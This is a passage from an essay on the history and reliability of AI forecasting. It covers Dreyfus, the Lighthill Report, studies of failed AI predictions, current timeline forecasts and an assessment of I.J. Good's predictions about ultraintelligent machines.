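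Hubert Dreyfus was largely right about programs that followed hand-written rules, though. Most systems that handle ambiguity today come from a rival approach. He and his brother Stuart later described one school that manipulated symbols and relied on logic, and another that simulated neurons and relied on learning and statistics. Modern neural networks belong to the second school but run on digital chips, and Dreyfus had not allowed for a digital computer that imitates something more like a brain.

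Shannon had a similar insight without drawing such a strong conclusion. In 1961, in remarks quoted by Muehlhauser, he suggested that recognising patterns and translating might require a new type of computer, in which groups of components work together and no single component has a simple function. This describes a neural network well. He also warned that people might find such a machine very hard to design. Two years later, he thought the question of what to do if machines took over was "a long way in the future".

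In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion of artificial intelligence. Lighthill spent two months reading and consulting researchers, including Good. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and several replies. He approved of work on practical automation and of computer models of the nervous system. He was much less impressed by the robot-building meant to connect the two, and found progress in speech recognition and translation "very disappointing".

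This was mostly fair as a description of 1972. He identified combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must search, as one obstacle. In a game with 30 legal moves per turn, looking six turns ahead means examining 729 million sequences, and looking eight turns ahead means examining 656 billion, so faster computers alone do not let a program look much further ahead.

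Lighthill's forecast held up less well. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, he expected that within 25 years automation would become ordinary engineering, brain modelling would join psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon the work in between. Researchers did not abandon that work, and phones now recognise and translate speech. He had also judged the chess programs of his time no better than amateurs, but a program beat a champion within his 25 years.

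McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, complained that Lighthill named many researchers but cited no specific papers. A more serious problem is that Lighthill's survey influenced the events it predicted. British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, so slow progress in Britain after 1973 is poor evidence that he judged the science correctly.

### Can anyone forecast it?

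Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. The predictions came from a search of the online literature, and 95 gave a timeline. Predicted dates up to 2100 had a standard deviation of 26 years among experts and 27 among non-experts. Over a third of all the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and those that had already failed followed the same pattern. Good's forecasts of 1959, 1962 and 1970 all fit this pattern too.

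They blame poor predictions on a lack of feedback. A weather forecaster learns by the next day whether she was right, but someone who predicts AI in twenty years may retire before finding out. They also argue that people can often schedule progress that needs steady work, but not progress that needs new ideas.

One weakness of the sample is that forecasters who know one another may share errors. In a collection of 65 forecasts from the same project, Muehlhauser found that 46 came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The 1972 survey also suggests that researchers who publish dates are more optimistic than those who answer a questionnaire.

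Expertise did not help much in the most famous cases either. Armstrong and colleagues compare Dreyfus with the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, who included McCarthy, Minsky and Shannon and hoped that ten people could make a significant advance in a summer. The organisers were the best experts available and had a careful plan. An observer at the time would have had good reason to trust them over Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, but would have been wrong.

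Forecasts still vary widely. On the forecasting site Metaculus in July 2026, the combined forecast of about 1,800 people put "weakly general AI" in August 2028, and that of about 1,900 people put the first general AI system in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with strong forecasting records, assuming that general AI arrives before 2100. Part of the gap comes from the institute's demanding definition, which requires a system to outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's dates are 24 and 21 years ahead, in the same range as Good's.

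*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, AI Futures, April 2026) estimates that the length of task an AI system can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Starting from the twelve hours that Anthropic cites for early 2026, that pace would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in late 2028. Such extrapolations can fail, as von Foerster's population curve did.

Past errors do not provide a simple way to correct new forecasts. An analysis for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament had underestimated how fast AI would improve on standard tests but overestimated growth in computing power and publications. Someone who makes every predicted date later because the optimists of the 1960s were wrong could end up with dates that are too late.

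### Good's undated predictions

Good predicted what machines would be like more accurately than when they would arrive. The table compares claims from his 1962 essay and 1965 monograph with what had happened by the end of 2026.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Success may require partly random networks that resemble the brain (1962) | Yes. The leading systems are neural networks that start from random settings. |
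| Reward and punishment will train the machine (1962) | Partly. Companies use them after training on huge amounts of text. |
| Its designers will not fully understand some of its decisions (1962) | Yes |
| Nearly perfect machine translation (1962) | Close for major languages, weaker for many others |
| Conversation in ordinary language (1965) | Yes |
| Music and poetry at great speed, mostly uninspired (1962) | Yes on speed. Readers disagree about the inspiration. |
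| America and Russia may build the first machines (1962) | Rivalry, but mainly between America and China |
| Giant strides in medicine every month (1962) | No |

Good also thought people would be able to program computers in ordinary typed language if and only if nearly perfect translation became possible, because both would require a deep analysis of meaning. The two abilities did improve together, and the same language models now do both. But the models learned from examples, without anyone first producing the analysis of meaning that Good expected.

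In a note, he suggested that people would say a machine had made a judgement when its programmers did not fully understand the logic of its decision, and that reinforcement was likely to lead to such decisions. Engineers today can inspect every number in a neural network and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer.

Good imagined a rivalry between machines, but the current rivals are governments. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on superintelligence, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). Neither government has proposed the merger that Good hoped for.

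Medicine shows no sign of the explosion. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 50 new drugs in 2024, compared with 53 in 1996. Approvals lag years behind discoveries, so a recent acceleration might not show up yet, but approvals would not still be near their 1996 level if medicine were making giant strides every month.

The translation and poetry entries are weaker evidence for Good's main prediction than they seem. He gave them as examples of what lesser machines could do if people had to settle for those, not as signs of ultraintelligence. Success at these tasks so far supports that fallback at least as well as his main prediction.

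### Has anyone built one?

One clear weakness is enough to rule a system out, because Good's definition covers *all* intellectual activities.

Some abilities come close to the standard or pass it. QbitAI (September 2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Few mathematicians could solve problems from so many specialities.

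No system known to the public meets Good's definition, and AI agents' research work shows the gap. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Those agents used models older than Astra, but *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. A machine that far surpassed every researcher would not need that help.

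### Missed dates and lucky details

Good predicted dates for when someone would build the machine, but his argument is about what will happen afterwards, so the machine's failure to appear in 1978 does not affect that argument.

A missed date is some evidence that a superintelligent machine will never be built. Suppose that in 1965 someone thought the machine had a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2000, a 25 percent chance of arriving later and a 25 percent chance of never arriving. Once 2000 passes without it, the chance that it will never arrive doubles to 50 percent, and so does the chance that it will arrive later. The missed date also shows that Good was a poor judge of how hard the first machine would be to build.

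A detail that came true is weak support for the larger prediction, for a similar reason. Suppose the chance that computers would hold conversations by 2026 was 90 percent if an intelligence explosion is coming and 80 percent if it is not. Someone who started with even odds should raise the chance of an explosion to only about 53 percent once computers hold conversations. Monthly leaps in medicine would be much stronger evidence, because hardly anyone expects them from ordinary progress. However, Good expected them only after the machine had been taught to design its successor, so their absence is not yet evidence against his prediction.
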